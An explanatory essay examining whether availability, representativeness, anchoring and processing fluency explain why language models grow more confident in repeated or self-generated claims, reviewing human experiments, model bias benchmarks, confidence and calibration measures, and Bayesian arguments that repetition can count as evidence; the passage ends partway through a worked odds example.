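# Repetition, familiarity and language model confidence: how far Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics explain it

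## What the judgment heuristics are and how a model's confidence is measured

A judgment heuristic is a shortcut for answering a hard question, such as how probable something is, by answering an easier one. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three of these shortcuts and the errors each one causes in human judgment. Researchers have since found a pattern that looks related in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model often becomes more confident in a claim when a user repeats it, or in an answer it wrote itself. People also rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones.

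This similarity does not show what causes the model's behaviour. A model may treat ease and familiarity as signs of truth, as people seem to do. It may instead treat each repetition as further evidence, which would sometimes be reasonable. Or it may favour text labelled as its own in the conversation. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of the human experiments and a clear definition of a model's "confidence", which researchers measure in several ways that do not always agree.

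### Availability, representativeness and anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman compared the heuristics to the way people judge distance. The more sharply people see an object, the closer it looks. This rule works well in clear weather, but in fog it leads people to overestimate distances. The heuristics are likewise generally useful but produce errors in predictable directions.

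Availability means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate, for example, by thinking of divorced acquaintances. In the best-known test, from *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) recorded four lists of 39 names, read out at one name every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex (such as Elizabeth Taylor or Richard Nixon) and 20 less famous people of the other (such as Lana Turner or William Fulbright). Some listeners wrote down every name they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

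Familiarity, rather than the true count, drove the judged frequency. However, one group did the recalling and another did the judging, so nobody observed a single person going from easy recall to a high estimate. The effect may also be smaller than 80 out of 99 suggests. When 195 Canadian undergraduates heard similar lists of 25 names, their judgments leaned only slightly towards the sex with the famous names, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Another of the 1973 experiments looks more reliable. It asked 152 people about five consonants, including K and R, that all appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first. For most of the five, 105 people thought the opposite. Words are easier to search for by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful 2016 replication of this task with about 2,900 participants.

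Repeating something strengthens the memory of it, and Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people take a strong association as a sign that the thing has occurred often. They cited experiments in which people judged words they had read aloud to be more frequent than words they had read silently. But they also allowed that people sometimes recall particular occurrences or keep something like a running count, so sensitivity to repetition does not by itself prove that people are using a shortcut.

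Representativeness means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In the experiment that Tversky and Kahneman used to illustrate it, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. One group learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how far apart the two groups should have been:

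odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the sketch as evidence

Both groups read the same sketch, so its strength as evidence cancels out when we compare their odds. This leaves the ratio of their starting odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), so the first group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the second group's for every sketch. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Both gave an estimate of 50% even for a sketch written to contain no useful information (a married man of 30, able and well liked). Without any sketch, people gave the correct 70% and 30%, so they knew how to use the base rate but stopped using it once they had a description to compare with a stereotype.

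Anchoring means starting from a given value and adjusting too little away from it. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number it showed, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. People can also anchor on their own partial calculations. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct product is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which was larger for the descending group. This kind of anchoring may be more relevant to language models, because they build on text they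 have already produced.

### The illusory truth effect

The human finding closest to the behaviour of language models is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. It comes from a separate line of research from the three heuristics, which began with Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other fields, and were plausible but obscure enough that few students would know the answer. Some appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings for the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings for the others did not change.

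Repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer, but the effect is modest. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to be published when their results are large, they estimated g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means the average repeated statement is rated truer than about 64% of new ones. Results varied considerably between studies, depending partly on the type of statement, the instructions people had when they first saw it, and whether it came with any cue to its truth.

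The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning how easy a statement feels to take in. People process a sentence faster the second time. They notice the ease but not its source, so they take it as a sign that the sentence is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) describes people making the same mistake when the ease comes from something else, such as a more legible print colour. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, add that people learn to trust fluency because it often goes with truth in daily life, which suggests that the habit may be partly rational. In their experiments, perceived truth kept rising with repetition, over as many as 27 showings.

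Fluency resembles availability in that people use a feeling of ease to answer a harder question, but the two differ in what feels easy. In the famous-names experiment, people had to recall instances and judge how many there were. In an illusory truth experiment, people judge whether a statement on the screen is true, so they don't need to recall anything.

Two findings and a rival theory complicate the fluency account. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) notes that the effect appears reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements mixed together, so it depends on how easy a statement is relative to those around it. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, point out that repetition produces the effect far more reliably than other ways of making a statement easy, such as changing its visual contrast, where results are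 mixed. If ease fully explained the effect, we would expect those methods to work too. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes an older rival view, from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people believe any idea they entertain and have to make an effort to unbelieve it afterwards. That would produce the effect without any feeling of ease.

There is also the matter of what repetition does to knowledge that people already have. Schmidt and Heck compared two models of the process, both devised by Lisa Fazio and colleagues. Each contains a probability K that a person retrieves the right answer from memory, a probability F that the person relies on fluency and says "true", and a probability G of guessing "true" when neither happens. The models differ in what comes first. For a false statement, they give the chance of a mistaken "true" as:

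- knowledge first: (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G
- fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a person has an 80% chance of knowing the answer, a 30% chance of relying on fluency and a 50% guessing rate. They accept the falsehood 13% of the time if knowledge comes first, and 37% if fluency comes first, because they often rely on the feeling of ease without searching their memory. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, and three new experiments by Schmidt and Heck also supported the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. However, the knowledge-first model remains viable if people know different amounts about true and false statements. Schmidt and Heck add that the fluency parameter, F, may not measure fluency alone, since familiarity or plain recognition would also raise it.

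Repetition also raises people's confidence in their truth judgments. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed 29,490 judgments from 247 people, who judged statements true or false and then rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 6. In all three data sets, confidence was higher for repeated statements. Repetition added between about 0.7 and 0.9 points when people judged a statement true, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when they judged it false. Confidence in a verdict is therefore different from belief in a claim, since repetition makes people surer even when they reject the claim. The effect of repetition was weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

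Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, found both effects again in 165 people, using statements laid out as Instagram posts. Showing like counts did not reduce either effect. They estimate from their model that a typical participant called a new statement true about 54% of the time and a repeated one about 89% of the time. This effect is much larger than the pooled estimate would suggest, but the statements were so obscure that their actual truth made no detectable difference to the answers, so participants had little besides repetition to go on.

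### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and a little to each of many alternatives. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

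The context window is the text that the calculation can draw on at any moment. In a chat it holds the user's messages, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own earlier replies. The replies are input like the rest, apart from the markers that show who wrote each turn. Reading this text does not change the weights, which are set in training. A claim can therefore become familiar to a model in two ways. It can appear many times in the training text and affect the weights, or it can appear several times in the context window and affect only the present conversation. Human experiments have no clean equivalent of this division, because everything a participant reads may leave a trace in memory.

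Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A base model's token probabilities estimate how a text will continue, but after post-training they also reflect which answers earned rewards. The base and post-trained models can therefore differ in confidence even where they have learned the same facts.

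Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N as it went along, the definition is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options at each step. If it assigns every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model, and a sentence usually becomes more predictable once it has appeared in the context window.

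Perplexity is therefore the obvious substitute for fluency in experiments on models, but an imperfect one. Fluency is an experience that researchers gauge through response times and ratings, while perplexity is a property of a string of words. Perplexity depends on phrasing and on how common the words are as well as on content, so a false cliché can easily have a lower perplexity than an awkwardly worded true statement. Low perplexity also does not show that the text's predictability led the model to label it true.

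### Ways of measuring a model's confidence

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. A researcher can measure its confidence in several ways.

The simplest measure is stated confidence, in which the researcher asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works with any chatbot, even if its developer reveals no internal numbers. But the model generates the reply "90%" token by token, just as it generated "Sydney", so habits of phrasing picked up in training can shape the reply.

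Researchers measure token-probability confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. The most direct measure is the probability of the answer itself. If a model answers "Sydney" after giving it a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, the researcher records 0.6. This works best in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer ("Sydney", "It's Sydney"), and longer answers score lower merely because they contain more tokens.

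P(True) gets around the wording problem. The researcher shows the model the question together with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of the word "true". Where the model puts some probability on other words, researchers often rescale so that "true" and "false" add up to one:

P(True) = p("true") / ( p("true") + p("false") )

This measure is well suited to testing for ownership bias because the proposed answer can come from any source. A researcher can present the same sentence as the model's own or as someone else's and compare the two values.

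Acceptance is a yes/no verdict on whether a claim is true. It is easy to collect but does not show how much the model's confidence changes. If a model always gives the more likely verdict, a rise in P(True) from 0.55 to 0.95 after repetition leaves the verdict at "yes", while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes it from "no" to "yes".

The measures can give different values for the same answer. A model could give "Sydney" a token probability of 0.6, a stated confidence of 90%, and a P(True) of only 0.4 when it gets "Sydney" back for checking. There is no special reason to treat any one of these numbers as the model's real confidence, and extending a finding about one measure to another requires separate evidence.

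The choice also limits what a result can show about heuristics. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all well behind current ones) on problems adapted from human research. Each model was given every problem twice, once with something likely to cause a bias and once without. To test anchoring, the biased version might ask whether a disease's prevalence is more or less than 80% before asking for an estimate. On the judgment problems, the models' answers on an 11-option scale shifted by between 2.7 and 7.7 percentage points on average. The pairing is a good design because it shows what each model does without the trigger. But the shift is an average over anchoring, neglect of base rates and two other biases, and it covers only written answers. It shows that these models respond to some of the same triggers as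 people, but not whether they use the same shortcut.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this comparison into a single number. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, for instance everything from 80% to 90%, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

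ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × | accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ |

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. For the 100 answers above, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, that group has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 falls to ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.20. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. When repeating a claim raises a model's confidence, calibration gets worse if the model was already overconfident and better if it was underconfident. Studies of repetition therefore have to compare the rise in confidence with any change in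 accuracy before counting it as an error.

People are often badly calibrated. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but in most studies it did so about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman also showed that changing the form of the question can turn overconfidence into excessive caution. One group considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each named a value that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. These events happened 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds for each. Events to which they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so this group was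 too cautious. The two groups presumably knew equally little about the quantities, so the difference came from how they were asked.

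## The view that models take ease and familiarity as signs of truth

On this view, repetition makes a claim easier for a model to produce or process, and the model is more confident in easier claims, regardless of the evidence. The case begins with people, who can become more confident when they receive information that mostly duplicates what they already have.

### The illusion of validity

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) proposed that people's confidence in a prediction depends on how much better the predicted outcome fits the information than other outcomes do. Consistent information gives a better fit. For example, people predict a B average more confidently for a student with Bs in two courses than for a student with an A and a C. Yet under the usual linear model of prediction, the two predictions should be equally accurate.

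Consistency is often a sign that two pieces of information overlap. Suppose two tests each have a correlation r with students' later grades, and a correlation ρ with each other. The best prediction from both tests together has a correlation R with the grades, where:

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If r is 0.4 and the tests are uncorrelated, R is about 0.57. If their correlation ρ is 0.8, R is only about 0.42, barely better than one test alone. If ρ is 1, the second test adds nothing because it is in effect a copy of the first.

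Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grade averages from two pairs of aptitude tests. They explained that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that only one pair was highly correlated. Participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, at every level of predicted grades (t = 4.80 with 129 degrees of freedom, which is very unlikely to be chance), even though that pair gave them less information. Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity, and noted that it often persists in people who know about it. Interviewers, for instance, trust their impressions of candidates even when they know that interviews predict performance badly. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of people feeling sure that a man is a librarian because his description fits the stereotype, even if the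 description is scanty, unreliable or out of date.

A claim that a user repeats is the extreme case, with ρ = 1. If a model's confidence worked like the participants', hearing the same claim five times would make it more confident, even though the last four statements added nothing. The experiment shows that redundant information can raise confidence, but it doesn't settle why. The participants may have counted two agreeing scores as two pieces of evidence, in which case their mistake had little to do with fit or ease.

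### From human shortcuts to measurements on models

A model could acquire such habits in two ways. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may pick up people's reasoning shortcuts from text people write. A model could also learn a similar shortcut on its own, because predictable statements are often true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" presumably appears in training text far more often than the same sentence about Sydney. If training rewards confidence that matches accuracy, relying on predictability would often help. Hassan and Barber think people learn to trust fluency in much the same way.

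In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) explicitly mapped models' false statements to six psychological phenomena. They described availability in a model as a tendency to draw heavily on information that its training data often repeats. They argued from examples and did not measure confidence. Their definition also ties availability to frequency, while the human experiments were interesting because the items that were easiest to recall were not the most frequent, as with the famous names. A model that gives the most common answer in its training text may just be estimating frequency well.

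The mapping needs to be more exact if evidence is to count against it. One way to set it out is:

| Human shortcut | Counterpart in a model | Prediction about confidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | How often the model gives the claim when someone asks the same question many times | Of two equally well-supported claims, the one the model gives more often gets higher confidence | Confidence is the same for both |
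| Representativeness | How closely the claim resembles typical true text, such as an encyclopaedia entry | A false claim with exact dates and a neutral tone gets higher confidence than a plainer version, and base rates make little difference | Style has no effect, or base rates have their full effect |
| Anchoring | An answer already in the context window | Answers and confidence move towards that value, even if it came from a wheel of fortune | A value that the prompt describes as random has no effect |
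| Fluency | Low perplexity | Anything that makes the claim more predictable raises confidence, even if it adds no evidence | Repetition raises confidence just as much when perplexity stays the same |

Testing the availability prediction requires measuring the model's stated confidence or P(True). The probability of the answer's own tokens already measures how readily the model produces the answer, so using it as the measure of confidence would make the prediction true by definition.

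The four shortcuts also have different implications for repetition. Fluency implies that confidence should keep rising as long as each repetition makes the claim more predictable, even in a context that gives no reason to believe it, such as a list of sentences to proofread. Anchoring implies that the first mention should have most of the effect, since a second mention of 65 leaves the starting point at 65. Availability implies that repetition matters only if it makes the model more likely to produce the claim itself. The implications of representativeness are the least clear. Five copies of a sentence do not resemble true text more than one copy does, but consistent information made people more confident in the experiment with the aptitude tests.

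### Anchoring in models

Researchers have given models many versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, and the evidence is strongest for anchoring. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200. The model then judged whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that number, and estimated how many he owned. Across 30 separate conversations in each condition, the average estimate was 21 books after a low number and 106 after a high one. Sixty people who did the same task averaged 22.5 and 80.5.

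Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 pairs of prompts set in 200 management scenarios. For anchoring, both prompts in a pair asked what percentage of a resource to allocate, and one first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than a given figure, such as 87%. The model could reason in writing before it chose one of 11 options from 0% to 100%. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a move from 40% to 60% gives 0.33. The models' anchoring scores averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 (WizardLM-2 7B) to 0.67 (Claude 3 Haiku). A program that chose at random averaged 0.00.

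Some of this effect may be reasonable. A manager whose colleague asks whether she will allocate more than 87% might take the number as a hint about what is normal. Similarly, in *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked models to estimate the jellybeans in a hidden jar after a friend guessed 750. The models picked 800 from the options 50, 200, 800 and 1,200, which was sensible because the friend's guess was their only information about the jar. The random numbers that Suri and colleagues used are a better test because they carry no information about John's books.

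All of these studies looked at written answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, looked at token probabilities in six small open models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. The prompts reported where a roulette wheel had landed and then asked for a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries. For every answer from 0% to 100%, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability pᵢ that the model gave it, rescaled the 101 values to add up to one, and computed an expected answer:

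expected answer = Σᵢ i × pᵢ

The expected answer was usually higher after the high anchor than after the low one, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. So an anchor can change the whole distribution of possible answers as well as the answer the model writes. But language models are generally more likely to produce a token that has just appeared in the context, and extra probability on "65" and similar numbers would also raise the expected answer. The shift therefore does not show that the model starts from the anchor and adjusts too little.

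### Representativeness and availability in models

The best-known test of representativeness is the Linda problem. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But it fits the description better, and 85% of participants in the original study chose it.

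Suri and colleagues wrote a new problem with the same structure, in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café. GPT-3.5 chose "an artist who likes to read" as more likely than "an artist" in 18 of 20 conversations, compared with 10 of 20 people. Shaikh and colleagues tested whether models neglect base rates by describing Mahesh, who is extremely smart and great at mental arithmetic. They asked whether he was more likely to be a police officer or a winner of the Fields Medal, which only a handful of mathematicians receive every four years. Most of the models they tried chose the medallist. GPT-4o chose the police officer, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not.

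Each of these results comes from a single problem and shows only which option the model picked. Malberg and colleagues tested for 30 biases, but none is called representativeness. The closest is stereotyping, on which GPT-4o scored only 0.06.

The evidence on availability is weaker still, because the usual tests do not measure ease of recall. Suri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two phones. Phone B was cheaper and had slightly better expert ratings, but the boss's brother had bought one and it had broken within a week. The model chose Phone A in all 20 conversations, and 14 of 20 people did the same. The story was in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. It may instead have given too much weight to one broken phone, which is weak evidence of poor quality.

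Malberg and colleagues asked models for the probability of some outcome, with and without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.13 on this test, compared with 0.60 for anchoring. Here too, the example is partly evidence. If a user asks how likely a product launch is to fail and mentions one that has just failed, a slightly higher estimate may be correct. Huang and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper on availability in support of one of their four families of bias, but they measure that family by whether a model's choice between two options depends on the order of the options. The choice depended on order in 30% to 66% of cases. This is a weakness, but the test does not measure ease of recall.

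A proper test would follow the famous-names experiment. It would use two kinds of item that are equally common, one of which the model produces more easily, and check whether the model judges that kind to be more frequent.

### Problems that models have seen before

Tversky and Kahneman's problems appear in many textbooks and web pages, so models' training data almost certainly includes them, along with the correct answers and people's typical mistakes. This can distort results. A model may answer correctly because it has learned the solution to that specific problem, or it may give the biased answer because so many texts report it.

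In early trials by Suri and colleagues, ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer to the Linda problem. The day after Suri described this in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had corrected the model using human feedback. This was one reason they wrote new problems. Another was that ChatGPT avoided questions about money, which many of the originals involve. Valencia-Clavijo kept the original question about African countries only to check that the method worked, and left it out of the overall results. The other questions covered different groups of countries, and some used new pairs of anchors, such as 15 and 70, with the same gap of 55 as in the original.

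Anchoring persists after this rewording, so models are probably not just reciting the 1974 result. But a model can still identify the type of puzzle when the story changes. Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-4o identified the question about Mahesh as a test of base-rate neglect. A capable model may therefore do well on such puzzles and still neglect base rates in ordinary conversation, where nothing signals a test.

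Every model in these studies dates from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. The studies measured estimates and choices, and none repeated a factual claim and recorded the model's confidence that it was true. They make it more plausible that models have something like these shortcuts, but they do not test the effect the shortcuts are supposed to explain.

### Similar answers and different causes

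Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Suri and colleagues set out three possible explanations for the errors that people and models share, and their results fit all three. Patterns in language may drive the errors in both. Or these patterns may drive the errors in models, while in people they only set off other processes, such as a tendency to save effort. Or models may have formed abstract concepts from language that work in much the same way as people's.

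A familiar sentence takes a person less effort to read, but a standard language model does about the same amount of calculation for a predictable token as for a surprising one. This is a particular problem for the comparison with fluency, because if a model uses ease at all, it must use predictability itself rather than a reduction in effort.

A model could also be imitating people, who write anchored estimates and stereotyped guesses, without using how easily it produces an answer as a cue. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing claims that are easy for a model but unfamiliar to people, such as facts about an obscure person who appears often in the training text. If the model is overconfident about these claims, it is probably not copying a human error.

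Huang and colleagues looked for causes inside the model because, they argue, behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias comes from a stable internal feature or from sensitivity to a prompt's wording. They recorded activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in that one encouraged a shortcut and the other warned against it. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from the activations with an average accuracy of 97.8%. However, the prompts contained different instructions, so the classifier may have detected the instruction instead of a bias.

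A second experiment is more informative because it changed the models' behavior. Huang and colleagues shifted the models' activations, while they were running, away from the pattern that went with the encouraging prompts. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. For the judgment problems, however, it also lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points, so the change was not specific to the bias. The researchers also found almost no similarity between the directions for the same bias in different models (the average cosine similarity was 0.01, where 1 means identical). This does not show whether the models share a shortcut, because the internal dimensions of separately trained networks have no natural correspondence and we would expect a value near zero either way.

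### Whether the heuristics are too vague to test

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that the heuristics are too loosely defined to explain even human judgment. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he complained that they "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when or how each heuristic operates, and too much because one of them will fit almost any result once it is known. If people ignore base rates, researchers can point to representativeness. If people overweight base rates, researchers can say that they anchored on the base rate. Both errors occur, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves described the second in problems about drawing coloured balls from an urn, where people adjust their starting odds much less than the evidence warrants.

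The same thing can happen with models. If five repetitions of a claim raise a model's confidence, a researcher can attribute the change to fluency, and if they lower it, to representativeness, on the grounds that the text now resembles spam. Shaikh and colleagues, for example, asked models how many times the letter "r" appears in "barrier", and the models wrongly answered 2. When the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave the correct answer, 3. Shaikh and colleagues took this as a sign of anchoring, but anchoring would have explained an answer of 4 at least as well.

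Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied to the charge of vagueness in the same issue of the journal. They argued that researchers do not need to define representativeness in advance, because they can measure it separately. In their experiments, one group ranked occupations by how closely a person's description resembled the typical member of each. A second group ranked the same occupations by how likely the person was to have them. A third group saw no description and ranked the occupations by how common they were. The first two rankings were almost identical. Neither the true base rates nor a warning that the descriptions were poor predictors brought the second ranking much closer to the third. Kahneman and Tversky also compared the heuristics to the Gestalt principles of perception, such as the tendency to see similar objects as a group. These principles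 are useful even though they do not predict what people will see in every picture.

This is a good answer to the charge that the heuristics can explain anything, at least where somebody has taken the separate measurement. It does not answer the complaint that nobody knows when each heuristic applies. Researchers studying models should therefore measure readiness, resemblance or perplexity before looking at confidence. They could copy the ranking experiment by asking a model in some conversations which claims sound most like typical true statements, and in others which claims are most probable. None of the batteries from 2024 to 2026 included separate measurements of this kind.

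Gigerenzer also disputed whether some of the supposed errors are errors. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible. In studies of the Linda problem, between 20% and 50% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the feminist movement. The question about the artist has the same ambiguity. A model trained on ordinary conversation might choose "an artist who likes to read" because the woman is reading, rather than because it misjudged a probability. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by asking for counts, such as how many of 100 people fit each description. Gigerenzer reported that asking for counts cut the share of people who made the error in the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less.

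Kahneman and Tversky replied that counts help mainly because they let people notice that one group contains the other. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. When 36 students estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 64% correctly gave a number for feminist bank tellers that was no larger than their number for bank tellers. When separate groups each estimated one of the two, the median answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer objected that the difference between groups was not an inconsistency, because no single person had given both answers.

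Researchers can get around this objection with language models by putting each question to the same model in a separate conversation, where it cannot compare the two. If the model still gives the larger number for feminist bank tellers, the inconsistency belongs to one system rather than to two groups of people. The same design works for repetition. Researchers can mention a claim once in one conversation and five times in another, ask for the model's confidence in each, and check whether differences in perplexity or readiness account for any change.

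## The view that repetition is evidence

It can be reasonable to become more confident in a claim after hearing it again. If two strangers tell a tourist that the museum closes on Mondays, she has better reason to believe it than if only one had. On this view, people and language models respond to repetition because repeated claims are often more likely to be true, and the response leads to errors only when they aren't.

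The view is partly compatible with the fluency account. People may notice that they have met a claim before because it feels easy to process, and relying on that feeling may still be sensible. The two accounts make different predictions when repetition carries no information about whether a claim is true. People who treat repetition as evidence should then ignore it, but people who respond only to ease should still find the repeated claim more convincing.

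### Why true claims recur

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) point out that the Great Pyramid has only one present height (they give 138.75 metres) but many plausible wrong ones. People who know the height all give the same figure, while wrong answers vary, so the true figure should come up more often than any particular false one.

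Repetition can be strong evidence when sources are independent. Suppose ten heights are equally likely at first, and each source gives the right one 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. After one report, the height it gives has a probability of 0.70. If a second source independently gives the same height, the probability rises to 0.98, because two sources rarely make the same mistake by chance. The argument is weaker for popular mistakes, such as taking Sydney for the capital of Australia, because sources that are wrong then tend to give the same wrong answer.

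To extend the argument to fluency, Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' rule:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) / [ p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false) ]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and assume that an encounter makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, so the probability that a fluent statement is true equals p(true), the share of encountered statements that are true. If that share is 90%, a fluent statement has a 90% chance of being true. They think the real share is high, because speakers mostly say what they believe and studies of encyclopaedias find few errors.

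This result is weaker than it may seem. Among statements a person has encountered, fluency doesn't help distinguish true ones from false ones. It only distinguishes encountered statements from new ones. One of the paper's reviewers worked through an example covering all possible statements, in which one statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of the true statements but only one in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent. A fluent statement then has about a one in four chance of being true, which is 250 times the starting probability. Fluency is strong evidence here, but the statement is still probably false, so repetition can justify raising one's belief in a claim without justifying accepting it.

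People can also learn to associate ease with falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which colour contrast made some training statements easy to read, and all the easy ones were false. Participants then judged easy statements less likely to be true than difficult ones, even when the ease came from repetition instead of colour contrast. A fixed habit of trusting ease would not reverse after training.

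### How far a report should change belief

For any claim C and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives one expression for the probability that C is true and another for the probability that it is false. Dividing the first by the second removes the overall probability of the evidence, which appears in both, and leaves the odds form used earlier for the engineers and lawyers:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [ P(C) / P(not C) ] × [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

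The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a yes/no claim has a prior probability of 0.10 and each source is 70% accurate, so it affirms the claim with probability 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. Suppose also that the listener hears every report, because three supporting reports are much weaker evidence if someone has withheld the ones that disagreed.

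- The starting odds are 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.111.
- The likelihood ratio for one report is 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33.
- After one report, the odds are 0.111 × 2.33 ≈ 0.259, and the probability is 0.259 / 1.259 ≈ 0.21.
- After three independent reports, the odds are 0.111 × 2.33³ ≈ 1.41, and the probability is 1.41 / 2.41 ≈ 0.59.

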